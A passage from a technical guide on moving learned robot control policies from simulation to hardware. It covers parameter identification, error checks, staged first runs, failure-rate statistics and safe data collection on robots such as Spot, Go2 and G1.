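An engineer who tested only on familiar trotting would have chosen the network, whose error was more than six times larger on the jump. In tests on a real Spot, a 34 kg four-legged robot, the researchers treated walking as a new task. The constrained fit's overall error was 17% higher for walking than for crawling, while the network's was 61% higher. The constrained fit also included a penalty for departing from the design values, so the comparison doesn't show how much the constraints contributed on their own.

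To judge whether an error is acceptable, engineers can run the same motion twice on the robot. The difference between the two recordings shows roughly how accurate any model could be. If the simulator's error on the new motion is much larger than that difference, they should add the motion to the fit and record a different kind of motion for the next test. If the model can then match both the old and new motions, it was probably short of data, but if it can match only one at a time, it is probably missing some physics.

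### Errors over longer predictions

A simulator can predict a robot's motion almost perfectly over a hundredth of a second and still be wrong over a full second. Suppose a joint has an inertia of 0.10 kg·m², the simulator uses 0.11, and the motor applies 1 N·m. The predicted acceleration is too low by 0.9 rad/s². After 0.01 s the predicted angle is off by 0.00005 rad, which most joint sensors can't detect, but after 0.3 s it is off by 0.04 rad, or more than 2 degrees.

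Engineers should therefore start the simulator from a recorded state, replay the recorded commands, and plot the error against the length of the replay. *ASAP* compared its models this way over several motion lengths. The shape of the curve suggests the cause of the error. Under a constant torque, a wrong inertia value causes a position error that grows with the square of time, while leaving a 10 ms delay out of the simulator puts a joint moving at 2 rad/s off by a steady 0.02 rad. Step commands are the best data to record next if the cause seems to be a delay, and faster motions are best if it seems to be inertia.

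Long replays without feedback are useless for a robot that balances. A humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum, so a small initial error in its tilt grows about 21-fold in one second, even in a perfect simulator. Replays of a few tenths of a second, restarted from many recorded states, are more informative.

### Physical plausibility

Every mass must be positive, and so must every friction coefficient. The inertia of a link also has to belong to a body that could exist. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be the moments of inertia about the link's three principal axes x, y and z. Each adds up the mass multiplied by its squared distance from one axis, so

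I₁ + I₂ − I₃ = ∫(y² + z²)dm + ∫(x² + z²)dm − ∫(x² + y²)dm = 2∫z² dm ≥ 0

The sum of any two of a link's principal moments of inertia must be at least as large as the third. No object can have moments of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 kg·m², even though all three are positive. *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) points out that positive masses and moments are enough to keep the robot's overall inertia matrix valid in every posture. A simulator may therefore run without an error message even if one of the robot's links is physically impossible.

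Khorshidi and colleagues enforce these conditions during the fit by requiring that the matrix

J = [ ½·tr(I)·1 − I , h ;  hᵀ , m ]

have only positive eigenvalues. Here m is the link's mass, h is the mass times the position of its centre, I is the inertia matrix about the link's origin, and 1 is the identity matrix. They also require the centre of mass to lie inside an ellipsoid drawn around the link. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* keeps values positive in another way, by fitting their logarithms.

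Constraints like these can hide a problem, because a parameter that would have gone negative stops just short of zero instead. Engineers should check for values at the edge of their permitted range. Plausible values can also be wrong. DROID, for example, estimated the mass of a door knob at two kilograms. Engineers can often correct such errors by weighing the part or recording a motion that the part affects more.

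### Agreement between fits

Repeating the fit on the same data from different starting values shows whether the recording determines the parameters. If one run returns a light link with high friction and another a heavy link with low friction, and both fit equally well, the data can't distinguish between these estimates, so the next recording should include a motion that does.

Fitting the model to separate recordings checks both the model and whether the robot behaves consistently. Suppose one recording gives an inertia of 0.098 kg·m² and another 0.110, each with a standard error of 0.002. The difference is more than four times its own standard error of 0.0028, so noise is unlikely to explain it. The joint may have warmed up, a screw may have come loose, or effects missing from the model may have biased the estimate differently in the two motions. If repeating the first motion gives a different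 estimate than before, the robot has probably changed.

Agreement between fits does not prove that an estimate is right. All the fits for Oaki and colleagues' arm, for example, used the same unchecked torque conversion factor.

### Patterns in the remaining error

If the model is complete, the error between measured and predicted torque should look like random noise. A simple test is the correlation between each error and the next. For 1,000 samples of pure noise, this correlation should be within about 0.06 of zero. A higher value means some effect persists from sample to sample, and plotting the errors against speed, angle, temperature and load can help find it.

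| Pattern in the error | Likely cause | What to record next |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sign with the direction of motion | Missing friction term | Slow sweeps both ways at several speeds |
| Repeats with every turn of the motor | Uneven magnetic pull or an off-centre gear | A very slow full turn |
| Jumps when the joint reverses | Play in the gears | Small swings around one angle |
| Drifts over several minutes | Warming motor or grease | The same motion cold and warm |
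| Grows with the load | Bending parts or load-dependent friction | The same motion with two known weights |
| Appears only during contact | Wrong contact model | Light contact with a force plate |

Small errors do not prove that the estimate is correct either, because the fitted parameters can compensate for missing physics, as they did when Hopper's torso mass was wrong.

### Stress tests in simulation

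Once the simulator passes these checks, engineers can use it to look for conditions under which the policy fails. The average reward in simulation is a poor guide to how well a policy will work on the robot. Shehata's third version had a lower average reward in simulation than the second, 35.4 compared with 40.3, but danced better on the robot. Its training had included slowly drifting errors in the robot's estimate of its position, so it learned not to follow that estimate as it drifted.

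The policy should work at the worst plausible parameters as well as at the fitted ones. With ten uncertain parameters, engineers can simulate all 1,024 combinations of high and low values. Fifty parameters have too many combinations to simulate, but an optimizer can search for the one that makes the policy perform worst. *ROBOGATE* (2026) looks for the boundary between success and failure in simulations of a Franka arm. The success rate fell to 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.55. For mass, the threshold was 0.42 kg, but the interval ran from 0.10 to 0.75 kg because the effect of mass depended heavily on the other parameters. Varying one parameter at a time would therefore miss dangerous combinations. A safety test also needs to require a success rate much higher than 50%.

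Delay is one of the most important things to combine with the others. The braking controller in the earlier example applies a torque of −kω every 0.01 s. If it has to use the previous measurement of the speed, the joint follows

ω_next = ω − (k·dt/I)·ω_previous

and the motion dies out only if k·dt/I is below 1, whereas without the delay the limit is 2. A gain of k = 4 seemed safe for every inertia from 0.04 to 0.10 kg·m². With one extra step of delay, the joint with an inertia of 0.04 swings back and forth forever. A test of low inertia alone would miss this, and so would a test of delay at the nominal inertia.

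Peak torque should stay below the limit of the weakest part, but heat depends on the average of the squared torque. Suppose a motor can sustain 5 N·m indefinitely, and a repeated hop requires 12 N·m for a fifth of each second and 2 N·m for the rest. The average torque is 4 N·m, but the root mean square is √(0.2·12² + 0.8·2²) = 5.7 N·m, so the motor will eventually overheat unless the robot pauses or uses a gentler policy.

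Engineers can test how the policy handles pushes by applying a known impulse in different directions and at different phases of a step. A 160 N push lasting 0.1 s changes the velocity of a 32 kg humanoid by 0.5 m/s. They should record how far the robot tilts and whether it recovers, because a policy that barely recovers in simulation will probably fall in reality.

Finally, engineers should test the exact file they will copy to the robot. Shehata replayed each exported policy in a second simulator, using the same software that runs on the G1. This can expose a wrong joint order or a faulty conversion, but some files with corrupted motor gains passed every software check, and the robot trembled, veered and fell. Shehata attributes the corruption to the random variation used in training, which had leaked into the gains. Comparing the gains in the file directly with the intended ones takes seconds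 and requires no robot.

### A staged first run

The first run should begin with the smallest test that could reveal a mistake. Engineers should write down the criterion for each stage beforehand, because a promising but imperfect run is tempting to accept. For a humanoid, the plan could look like this, with numbers adapted to the robot.

| Stage | What happens | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The manufacturer's controller moves the robot. The policy computes commands, but the motors don't receive them | Sensor readings lie within the training range, and commands arrive on time and within limits |
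| Suspended, low gain | With the policy off, the joints move slowly to its starting pose, first at low gain and then at the final gain | Every joint turns the right way, and tracking errors are within 20% of the simulated ones |
| Standing for 5 seconds | The feet carry the robot, the hoist is slack, and the policy is on | Tilt stays below 5 degrees and the safety filter changes no command |
| Short, slow task | Runs of 5, 10 and 20 seconds with the hoist slack | Peak torques are within 20% of the simulation, and no motor exceeds its limit for starting another run |
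| Full task | Full length and speed, at first with the hoist | The robot completes the number of runs agreed beforehand without a fall or a stop |

Engineers should keep a balancing policy off while the robot hangs, to avoid an accident like DeREK's. An arm's policy can run at low gain above a cleared table. But lower gains change how the robot responds, and a policy that depends on stiff joints may fail at half the stiffness, so engineers should simulate every reduced setting first. Shehata's start procedure, with a crane attached, took three seconds to move the G1 from its measured pose to the default one and another five to blend in the policy.

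If a run fails its criterion, the team should find the cause before trying again. It should return to the first stage whenever the policy, payload or motor settings change. The team can also compare the recording from each successful stage with the simulator's prediction, which may reveal a growing discrepancy before the robot falls.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A policy outputs a command even in a state unlike any in its training. A separate monitor can detect such states and start the fallback controller.

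In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) used simulated sensor data from a G1 to train a monitor, a network that reconstructs the expected readings and estimates how much each one normally varies. It runs 50 times per second and raises an alarm when any single reading or the whole set is extremely improbable. The researchers set the thresholds from three one-minute runs on the real robot, then tested the monitor on 15 normal runs and 63 with added problems such as delays, payloads, pushes and motor failures. It detected 89% of the problems and missed about seven.

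On a policy's first run, there are no recordings of normal operation to set the thresholds from. Munn and colleagues' method can use simulated data instead, but the alarm may then respond to the reality gap. This is useful during a first run, since a false alarm does little harm if the robot can stop safely.

The alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback controller to stop the robot. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the controller can still do so from the robot's current state. The training simulations start from states logged on the real robot, so simulation errors can build up only during the stop. If the robot is already falling, just damping its joints is a poor fallback. In a test reported by *SafeFall*, damping led to a peak joint force of 4,780 N, compared with 2,444 N for a policy trained to fall protectively.

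Switching back and forth between the policy and the fallback can also cause trouble. *PROOF* (2026) lets a legged robot ignore its camera when the view of the terrain seems unreliable, and notes that a simple on-off switch may flip repeatedly and disturb the policy. During a first run, the fallback should stay in control until the operator resets it.

### Checking a policy against real data before deployment

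In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use unfamiliar data to decide whether a policy may run. Their method, UARL, uses several critics, which are networks that predict the total reward the policy will earn from a given state and command.

1. Train the policy and the critics in simulators with a narrow range of parameters.
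2. Collect simulated data from just outside this range, and train the critics to predict accurately inside it but inaccurately, and so differently from one another, outside it.
3. Feed the critics recordings of a safe default policy on the real robot.
4. If their predictions disagree by more than a threshold, widen the range, continue training and check again.
5. Deploy the policy once the disagreement stays below the threshold.

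The threshold comes from the critics' disagreement on 100 rollouts in familiar simulators. Step 3 makes the method relevant to safety because the new policy never runs on the robot during the check.

Danesh and colleagues tried this on an ANYmal-D, using ten real rollouts of a default policy. They first trained a new policy with between −1 and +1 kg of added mass. It walked steadily in simulation, but the critics' disagreement exceeded the threshold, so the method blocked deployment. After the researchers widened the range to ±3 kg and trained for another 1,000 steps, the policy passed. They adjusted the range of ground friction in the same way. The robot then walked in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, and with a 3 kg payload, without a failure or an overheated motor.

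The result is encouraging, but the researchers don't report running the blocked policy on hardware, so we don't know whether the robot would have fallen. They also don't say how many trials they ran. In simulations of a four-legged robot whose mass changed, disagreement was high when the policy performed badly and decreased as the policy improved, which is better evidence that disagreement is related to performance.

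In another simulated test, friction rose abruptly from 0.5 to 0.8 during a run. UARL's critics reacted sharply, but those of three competing methods did not. However, the competing methods had been trained on data with a friction of 0.8, so this was not a new condition for them.

UARL varies only one parameter at a time, and Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that it needs representative real data. For example, ten recordings of slow walking can't show whether a policy is ready to jump.

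### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a streak would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The approximation 3/n works well when n is above about 30.

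| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

SimOpt's 20 successful drawer openings are thus compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. Shehata's G1 completed the 43-second dance three times in a row without a rope, which shows that the policy can do it, but three runs are too few to tell much about how often it will fall. A single failure in 20 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 22%. The team can't discard that failure unless it has changed the policy, in which case the earlier successes no longer count either.

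Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable reliability requires about 356 trials of each policy. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, and there was still an 11% probability that the second was better.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and representative of later use. *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, the same operator and continuous operation can make their outcomes dependent. Twenty runs on one floor in one afternoon may repeat the same easy test, and they don't show how the robot behaves on a wet floor or with worn gears. Independence is easier to arrange in simulation. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026) draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode.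 But if 10,000 simulated runs produce no failures, the resulting 0.03% upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulator.

Showing that a robot falls less than once in a thousand runs would take about 50 hours of failure-free operation at one minute per run, not counting resets and repairs. For rarer or more serious harm, the evidence has to come from something other than counting failure-free runs. It helps to measure how close the robot came to failing. If it falls at a tilt of 20 degrees, 20 runs in which it never exceeded 6 degrees are more reassuring than 20 in which it reached 19. These measurements can't rule out a sudden failure, such as a foot catching on a cable.

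Independent protection can lower the risk much further. If 20 runs without a failure bound the policy's failure rate at 14%, and 30 successful stops bound the fallback's at 10%, the chance that both fail in the same run is at most about 1.4%, provided that their failures are unrelated. A wrong estimate of the robot's tilt, however, could make both fail together. A fence with enough clearance still protects people in that case, and its strength can be tested without running the policy.

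## When a learned policy has to collect the data

Some parameters can be identified only from motions that neither a script nor an old log can supply. Swinging a leg in the air gives no information about how the foot grips the ground, and a log of slow walking contains no jump landings. To perform the necessary motions without falling, a robot needs a controller that can already walk, jump or handle objects. On many robots, the only such controller is a learned policy.

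Motor saturation is one example. Sobanbabu and colleagues model the torque that a motor delivers as

τ_motor = κ·tanh(τ_PD/κ)

where τ_PD is the torque the tracking controller requests and κ is a constant for each type of joint. They estimated κ at about 25 N·m for the thigh joints of a Unitree Go2. A request for 5 N·m then produces 4.93 N·m, a shortfall of 1.3% that friction easily hides, but a request for 20 N·m produces only 16.6 N·m, a shortfall of 17%. Gentle chirps would hardly reveal κ, yet a jump depends on it. When the researchers included this effect in the simulator, the error in the robot's forward jumps was 45% smaller than with ideal motors. A bench test can load a single motor this hard, but it can't reproduce the forces between legs, trunk and ground during a landing.

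### A biped with no walking data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, needed walking data from the Darwin OP2, a small humanoid with 20 motors, but had no controller that could make it walk. When the robot followed their hand-made stepping motion, it fell immediately. They also expected, but did not test, that a loop like SimOpt's would fail on a biped, because the robot would fall so quickly under early policies that the recordings might not contain enough information to correct the simulator.

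Yu and colleagues split the identification into two stages. Before training, they sent step commands to each motor while the robot hung in the air, and ran scripts that made it stand up and fall in different directions. They fitted the simulator to all the recordings, then refitted it to random subsets. The training range for each parameter ran from its lowest to its highest value across the refits, widened by 10%, so parameters that depended more on the choice of recordings got wider ranges. Estimates of the torque limit, for instance, fell into two groups, depending on whether the recordings included ground contact. They took this as a sign that the model still lacked something.

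The researchers trained a policy with three extra inputs. During training, a second network computed these inputs from the 14 uncertain parameters, so the policy learned to walk differently in different simulators. On the real robot, the researchers searched for the three input values directly. They tried five random settings, then used Bayesian optimization to choose 20 more, and scored each by how far the robot walked before losing its balance. The 25 trials took less than 15 minutes.

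With the best settings, the robot could walk forward, backward and sideways to the edge of its board, 0.8 m away. Policies trained on the single best fit, or on the whole range without the extra inputs, did not get that far. Yu and colleagues ran each policy only five times, so the comparison is rough.

This method kept half-trained policies off the robot, but it did not prevent falls. A trial ended when the robot lost its balance or reached the end of its power cable, so the search could cause up to 25 falls, and a yoga mat cushioned them. That is acceptable for a small robot but not for a full-size humanoid. The search selected the three numbers only for how far they made the policy walk, so they aren't physical parameters. A team that wants masses and friction coefficients would have to refit the simulator to the recordings.

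### Keeping the controller and changing its commands

If a walking policy already works on the robot, engineers can keep its weights fixed and choose only the commands they give it, such as speed, direction and gait. The feedback that keeps the robot upright stays as they tested it, and the motion still varies enough to identify the robot's parameters. SPI-Active, the method of Sobanbabu and colleagues, is based on this idea.

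1. Collect a first set of recordings with simple commands and existing policies, and fit the parameters to get a provisional estimate ξ̂₁.
2. In a simulator with these parameters, search for a sequence of commands c that would make the next recording as informative as possible.
3. Run this sequence on the robot and fit the parameters again.

Step 2 solves

minimize over c:  tr( F(ξ̂₁, c)⁻¹ ) + penalty if the simulated robot falls

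where F is the Fisher information, as in the planning of scripted motions. The penalty is essential, because the most informative states are often close to a fall. Suppose a humanoid tips rigidly about its feet with angular acceleration β·sin φ, where φ is the tilt and β depends on the robot's height and mass distribution. In one time step dt, a small error in β changes the predicted tilt rate in proportion to sin φ·dt. The information about β therefore grows with sin² φ, and a step at a tilt of 20 degrees provides about 15 times as much as one at 5 degrees. An optimizer that counts only information would make the robot lean as far as it can.

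The Go2's walking policy accepts 14 commands, of which the researchers optimized seven: forward, sideways and turning speed, the roll and pitch of the body, and two numbers that select the gait. A 40-second recording has about 2,000 time steps, too many to optimize separately, so they described the speeds and body angles with smooth curves and allowed one gait per four-second segment. They used the same evolutionary search, CMA-ES, to choose the commands and to fit the parameters. For the fit, they replayed clips of 0.05 to 2 seconds in simulation, starting each from a recorded state, and compared the simulated and real motion of the trunk and joints.

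The researchers then trained new policies on the fitted simulators and measured their errors on the real robots. The table gives these errors relative to the error of a policy trained on the design data with the payload added, which is set to 1.00.

| Task | Design data, wider randomization | Fit to the first recordings | Fit after the optimized commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
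| Go2, jump with a turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Go2, following a commanded speed | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Go2, following roll and pitch angles | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| G1, following a commanded speed | 1.10 | 0.87 | Not tested |

The paper's headline improvement of 42–63% leaves out the roll and pitch task, where the improvement was 27%. In a separate comparison of forward jumps, a second round of recordings reduced the error more with optimized commands than with random ones, so the gain did not come just from having more data.

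The fitted parameters are less convincing than the jumps. The robot carried a 4.7 kg payload, but the estimated mass of its trunk was only 2.4 kg higher than without the payload. The trunk's estimated inertia about its roll axis rose from 0.025 to 0.391 kg·m², which the researchers consider too large for that payload. They suspect that even the optimized motion did not excite roll and pitch enough. The fit also penalizes departures from the design values, which may have kept the mass estimate too low.

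The method also strains the hardware, because the optimized commands led to higher speeds and more pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together. These motions give informative data but also heat the motors, as *ASAP*'s two broken humanoids show. Sobanbabu and colleagues don't report how often the Go2 fell while collecting data. Their penalty prevents falls only in a simulator with the provisional parameters, and even the final estimate missed about half the payload. Engineers should therefore check the planned commands across the whole plausible range of parameters, as they would for a scripted motion.

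The search should also include only commands and combinations of commands that the policy has already followed on the robot. A robot that can walk fast and hold a large roll angle separately may fall when commanded to do both. Seven commands have 128 combinations of high and low values, so it is easier to start with a small range and widen it.

On the G1 humanoid, the researchers used only the first set of recordings. They say its many joints and the danger of falls make the second stage difficult. The results therefore support the method for a four-legged robot but don't show that it is safe for a humanoid.

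### A policy trained to explore

Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, give the learned policy more freedom. They train a new policy in simulation for the sole purpose of collecting information:

minimize over π:  E_{ξ∼q₀} [ tr( F(ξ, π)⁻¹ ) ]

Here π is the exploration policy and q₀ is a distribution over plausible parameters, since the true ones are unknown. The policy then runs on the real robot, often for a single episode. The researchers fit the simulator to the data from that run, then use the fitted simulator to work out how to do the actual task.

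The argument is that exploring takes less precision than performing the task. Hitting a ball to a target requires knowing the ball's mass, but almost any contact with the ball will reveal it. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator may therefore explore well even if it would fail at the task. In one simulated test, the table had three areas with different friction, and the policy learned to hit the ball into all three. A competing method mostly left the ball where it started.

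Memmel and colleagues tried two tasks on a real Franka arm. In the first, the arm had to balance a rod on a ledge without knowing how its mass was distributed. It succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, whereas a policy trained with domain randomization and no exploration failed in all 9. The arm did worst when the centre of mass was near the middle of the rod, because the recording was then ambiguous. In the second task, the arm had to shoot a puck into a target zone on a waxed board. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for domain randomization. The samples are small, and the real tests did not include a scripted exploration, such as pushing the rod near each end, which might have collected the same information.

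If the simulator is wrong, very little keeps the exploration policy safe. The paper describes no safety filter or fallback for the real runs. In the rod task, the policy could move the gripper only horizontally, so it could not press it into the table. This is probably the most important protection. Randomizing over q₀ gives some protection against a wrong mass or friction coefficient, but none against anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulated table is always empty, the policy does not learn to avoid a camera stand on the real one.

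ASID needs only one episode, which also reduces the risk. But that episode is still the first run of a new policy, trained to seek out states where the robot's motion depends heavily on unknown parameters. On a walking robot, these states include the large tilts in the example above. ASID is therefore best suited to an arm with limited force and a small workspace.

### Expanding from settings known to be safe

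Safe Bayesian optimization begins with a setting that already works and tries only settings that are very likely to be safe as well. For data collection, a setting x could be the commanded walking speed, and the safety measure h(x) could be the number of degrees between the robot's largest tilt in the run and its tilt limit. A Gaussian process fitted to the earlier runs gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for h(x). After n runs, the safe set S_n is

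S_n = all x′ for which some x in S_{n−1} satisfies  l_n(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h_min

L is the most h can change per unit of x, and h_min is the smallest margin the engineers accept. Suppose the robot has walked at 0.4 m/s with a margin of 8 degrees, and the lower bound on that margin, which allows for noise, is 7 degrees. If L is 20 degrees per m/s and h_min is 2 degrees, the robot may walk at up to 0.4 + (7 − 2)/20 = 0.65 m/s. If the lower bound at that speed is then 5 degrees, the limit rises to 0.80 m/s.

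The SafeOpt algorithm chooses the next trial from the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best. Among these, it picks the one with the widest gap between the upper and lower confidence bounds, u(x) and l(x). To identify a robot's dynamics, it could maximize the information in the recording and treat the tilt margin as a separate constraint.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the margin actually shrinks by 40 degrees per m/s, the robot exceeds its tilt limit by 2 degrees in the first run at 0.65 m/s. The margin can also drop abruptly, such as at the speed where the feet begin to slip, and then no reasonable L is large enough. The method also needs a safe starting point. Yu and colleagues' search over three numbers would have been small enough for safe Bayesian optimization, but they knew of no setting that let their robot walk. They used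 ordinary Bayesian optimization, with no safety limit, and treated a fall as a low score.

Hardware experiments support this approach. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2016) used SafeOpt to tune a flying quadrotor's controller, starting from one that was safe but performed poorly. They replaced the constant L with the Gaussian process's lower bound, so the guarantee depended on that model being right. The method suits a handful of controller gains or walking commands, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network.

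### Stability certificates

A related method tracks safe states rather than safe settings. It uses a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero when the robot is balanced and grows as it moves away from balance. If V decreases at every step from all states with V(x) ≤ c, a robot that starts in this region stays there. When the dynamics are uncertain, V must decrease even for the worst next state that is plausible under the learned model.

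Suppose x measures how far a robot is from balance, and V = x². The model predicts x_next = 0.8x, with an error of at most e(x). V is certain to decrease if 0.8|x| + e(x) < |x|, which simplifies to e(x) < 0.2|x|. Suppose the data cover |x| up to 0.3, where the error is at most 0.01, and the error bound grows by 0.5 per unit of |x| beyond that. V is then certain to decrease for |x| between 0.05 and about 0.46, and a robot already within 0.05 of balance stays there. The certified region therefore extends further than the data. If the robot collects data out to 0.45 and the error there is also at most 0.01, the region grows to about 0.71.

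Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their method takes each measurement at the state and command where the model is most uncertain, choosing only from pairs for which both the state and the predicted next state lie in the certified region. They used it to improve a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

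The method needs an initial policy that is stable near balance, dynamics that change smoothly, and a correct bound on the model's error. Foot contact violates the smoothness assumption because forces change abruptly when a foot lands. Checking the condition for a whole robot is also very difficult. Sobanbabu and colleagues describe the Go2's state with 37 numbers, and a grid with just ten values for each would have 10³⁷ points. A certificate is more realistic for one joint or a simplified model of balance.

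### Making intermediate policies less dangerous

Some projects have to run several versions of a policy on the robot because the design keeps changing. *Learning Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (Xie, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes this process for a two-legged robot. Engineers can change the reward in each round, but they also train the new policy to reproduce state-command pairs recorded from the previous one. Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs were enough to represent a policy that walks at various speeds. In their review, Muratore and colleagues consider the intermediate policies from this iterative design reasonably safe to run.

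A policy similar to one that has already worked is less likely to behave unexpectedly, but it can still fail. For example, when the joint's inertia is 0.04 kg·m², the braking controller with a delayed measurement is stable at a gain of 3.9 and unstable at 4.1. Small changes are safe only if the previous policy was well away from such a limit.

On a robot arm, a conventional controller can operate between the policy and the motors. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization*, Kaspar, Muñoz Osorio and Bock (2020) trained a policy to put a peg into a hole with a KUKA arm. The policy directs the gripper's motion, and the controller calculates the joint torques and keeps the arm within its joint and workspace limits. The researchers identified the arm's dynamics before training, and the policy transferred to the real arm without randomized dynamics.

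With this arrangement, a bad policy can do only limited damage, especially if the controller also limits how far ahead of the gripper the policy can place its target, as it does on Yin and colleagues' arm. Such a layer helps a walking robot less, because a sequence of gentle, permitted commands can still make it fall.

*Robot Trains Robot* instead uses external equipment to protect the robot. ToddlerBot, a 3.4 kg humanoid, learns while walking on a treadmill, with four elastic ropes connecting its shoulders to a robot arm. A sensor measures the force in the connection. The arm moves horizontally with the humanoid to avoid dragging it, and gradually reduces its support by lowering 2 cm over 50,000 steps. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls too hard, the arm lifts it and starts the next attempt.

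In the tests, the amount of support affected the data as well as the hardware. With little support from the start, the humanoid fell often, and the poor data slowed its learning. With constant strong support, it learned to depend on the arm and did badly when the arm was lower. A fixed arm often pulled the humanoid backwards. With the gradual schedule, 20 minutes of training on the robot doubled its walking speed.

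The policy was already trained in simulation, and on the robot the researchers adjusted only a short list of numbers that describe the dynamics to it, much as Yu and colleagues did. When they fine-tuned the entire policy instead, its performance improved at first and then collapsed. The force sensor is also useful for identification, because engineers can keep recordings in which the arm supports part of the humanoid's weight if the simulator includes the measured rope force. But this humanoid is light and its motors can work continuously for more than an hour, so these results don't show that the method would protect a G1.

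### Leaving the failures in simulation

An unfinished policy can still collect useful data if it runs only in simulation. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) trains an expert policy in simulation and saves copies of it at several stages. For a Go2, these range from the untrained network to a version about two fifths of the way through training. About half of the simulated runs use one of the saved copies, and the method also adds random disturbances to the commands. The resulting data contain many mistakes and recoveries, at no risk to the robot.

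From these data they train a world model, a set of networks that predicts the consequences of a sequence of commands and how desirable those consequences are. A planner on the robot compares many sequences and carries out the most promising one. The data from the early policies were valuable. When the researchers trained on the same amount of data from the expert alone, success in a simulated peg task fell from 90% to 10%, probably because the expert's data contained few mistakes and the model could not distinguish good commands from bad ones.

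The real robot then supplies 15 to 30 minutes of data, which are used to update only the part of the model that predicts motion. On a Teflon-covered slope, the original model predicted that the Go2's foot would hold, but it slipped. The updated model predicted the slip, and its prediction error on a recording not used for the update was 75% lower. Across two arm tasks and two walking tasks, the method typically scored about twice as high as the best alternative.

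With this method, the robot still runs intermediate controllers. In the first round on the robot, the planner relies on an uncorrected model, and Levy and colleagues point out that planners exploit a model's errors where it was trained on too little data. The update also accepts demonstrations and other recordings, so engineers could first correct the model with data from a trusted controller before the planner takes over. As with *HumanoidNDM*, engineers have no physical parameters to inspect afterwards.

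### Conditions for collecting data with a learned policy

A learned policy should collect data on a robot that can fall or injure someone only if all of these conditions hold.

1. The team has calculated what scripted motions, existing logs and the manufacturer's controller can reveal, and a parameter that matters for the task is still too uncertain.
2. The policy has finished training and has passed a staged first run on the same robot, with the same payload and motor settings.
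3. Only a few bounded inputs, such as speed and gait, change between recordings. The weights stay fixed, and nobody adds exploration noise directly to the motor commands.
4. The planned inputs keep the robot within its limits in simulations across the whole plausible range of parameters and delays, not just at the best estimate.
5. Each new setting is close to one that has already worked on the robot, and the measured margins were large enough to justify the step.
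6. The safety filter, the fallback controller and the hoist work without the policy, and everyone stays out of the robot's reach.
7. The team has decided in advance how many runs to make, how hot the motors may get and how precise the estimate has to be. After a fall or an unexplained intervention by the filter, the runs stop until someone has found the cause.

The first policy from a loop like SimOpt's usually fails the second condition because the simulator has not been corrected yet. ASID's exploration policy could meet the conditions on an arm after its own staged run, if its commands are restricted. Yu and colleagues' random settings fail the fifth condition, which was tolerable only because their robot was small and fell on a mat.

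If no policy meets the conditions, engineers can leave the parameter uncertain and train over a wide range of values, but this reduces performance. In the tests on the Go2, the error in the forward jump was 75% larger with wider randomization than with ordinary randomization. The loss may be small enough to accept for a robot that only has to walk slowly.
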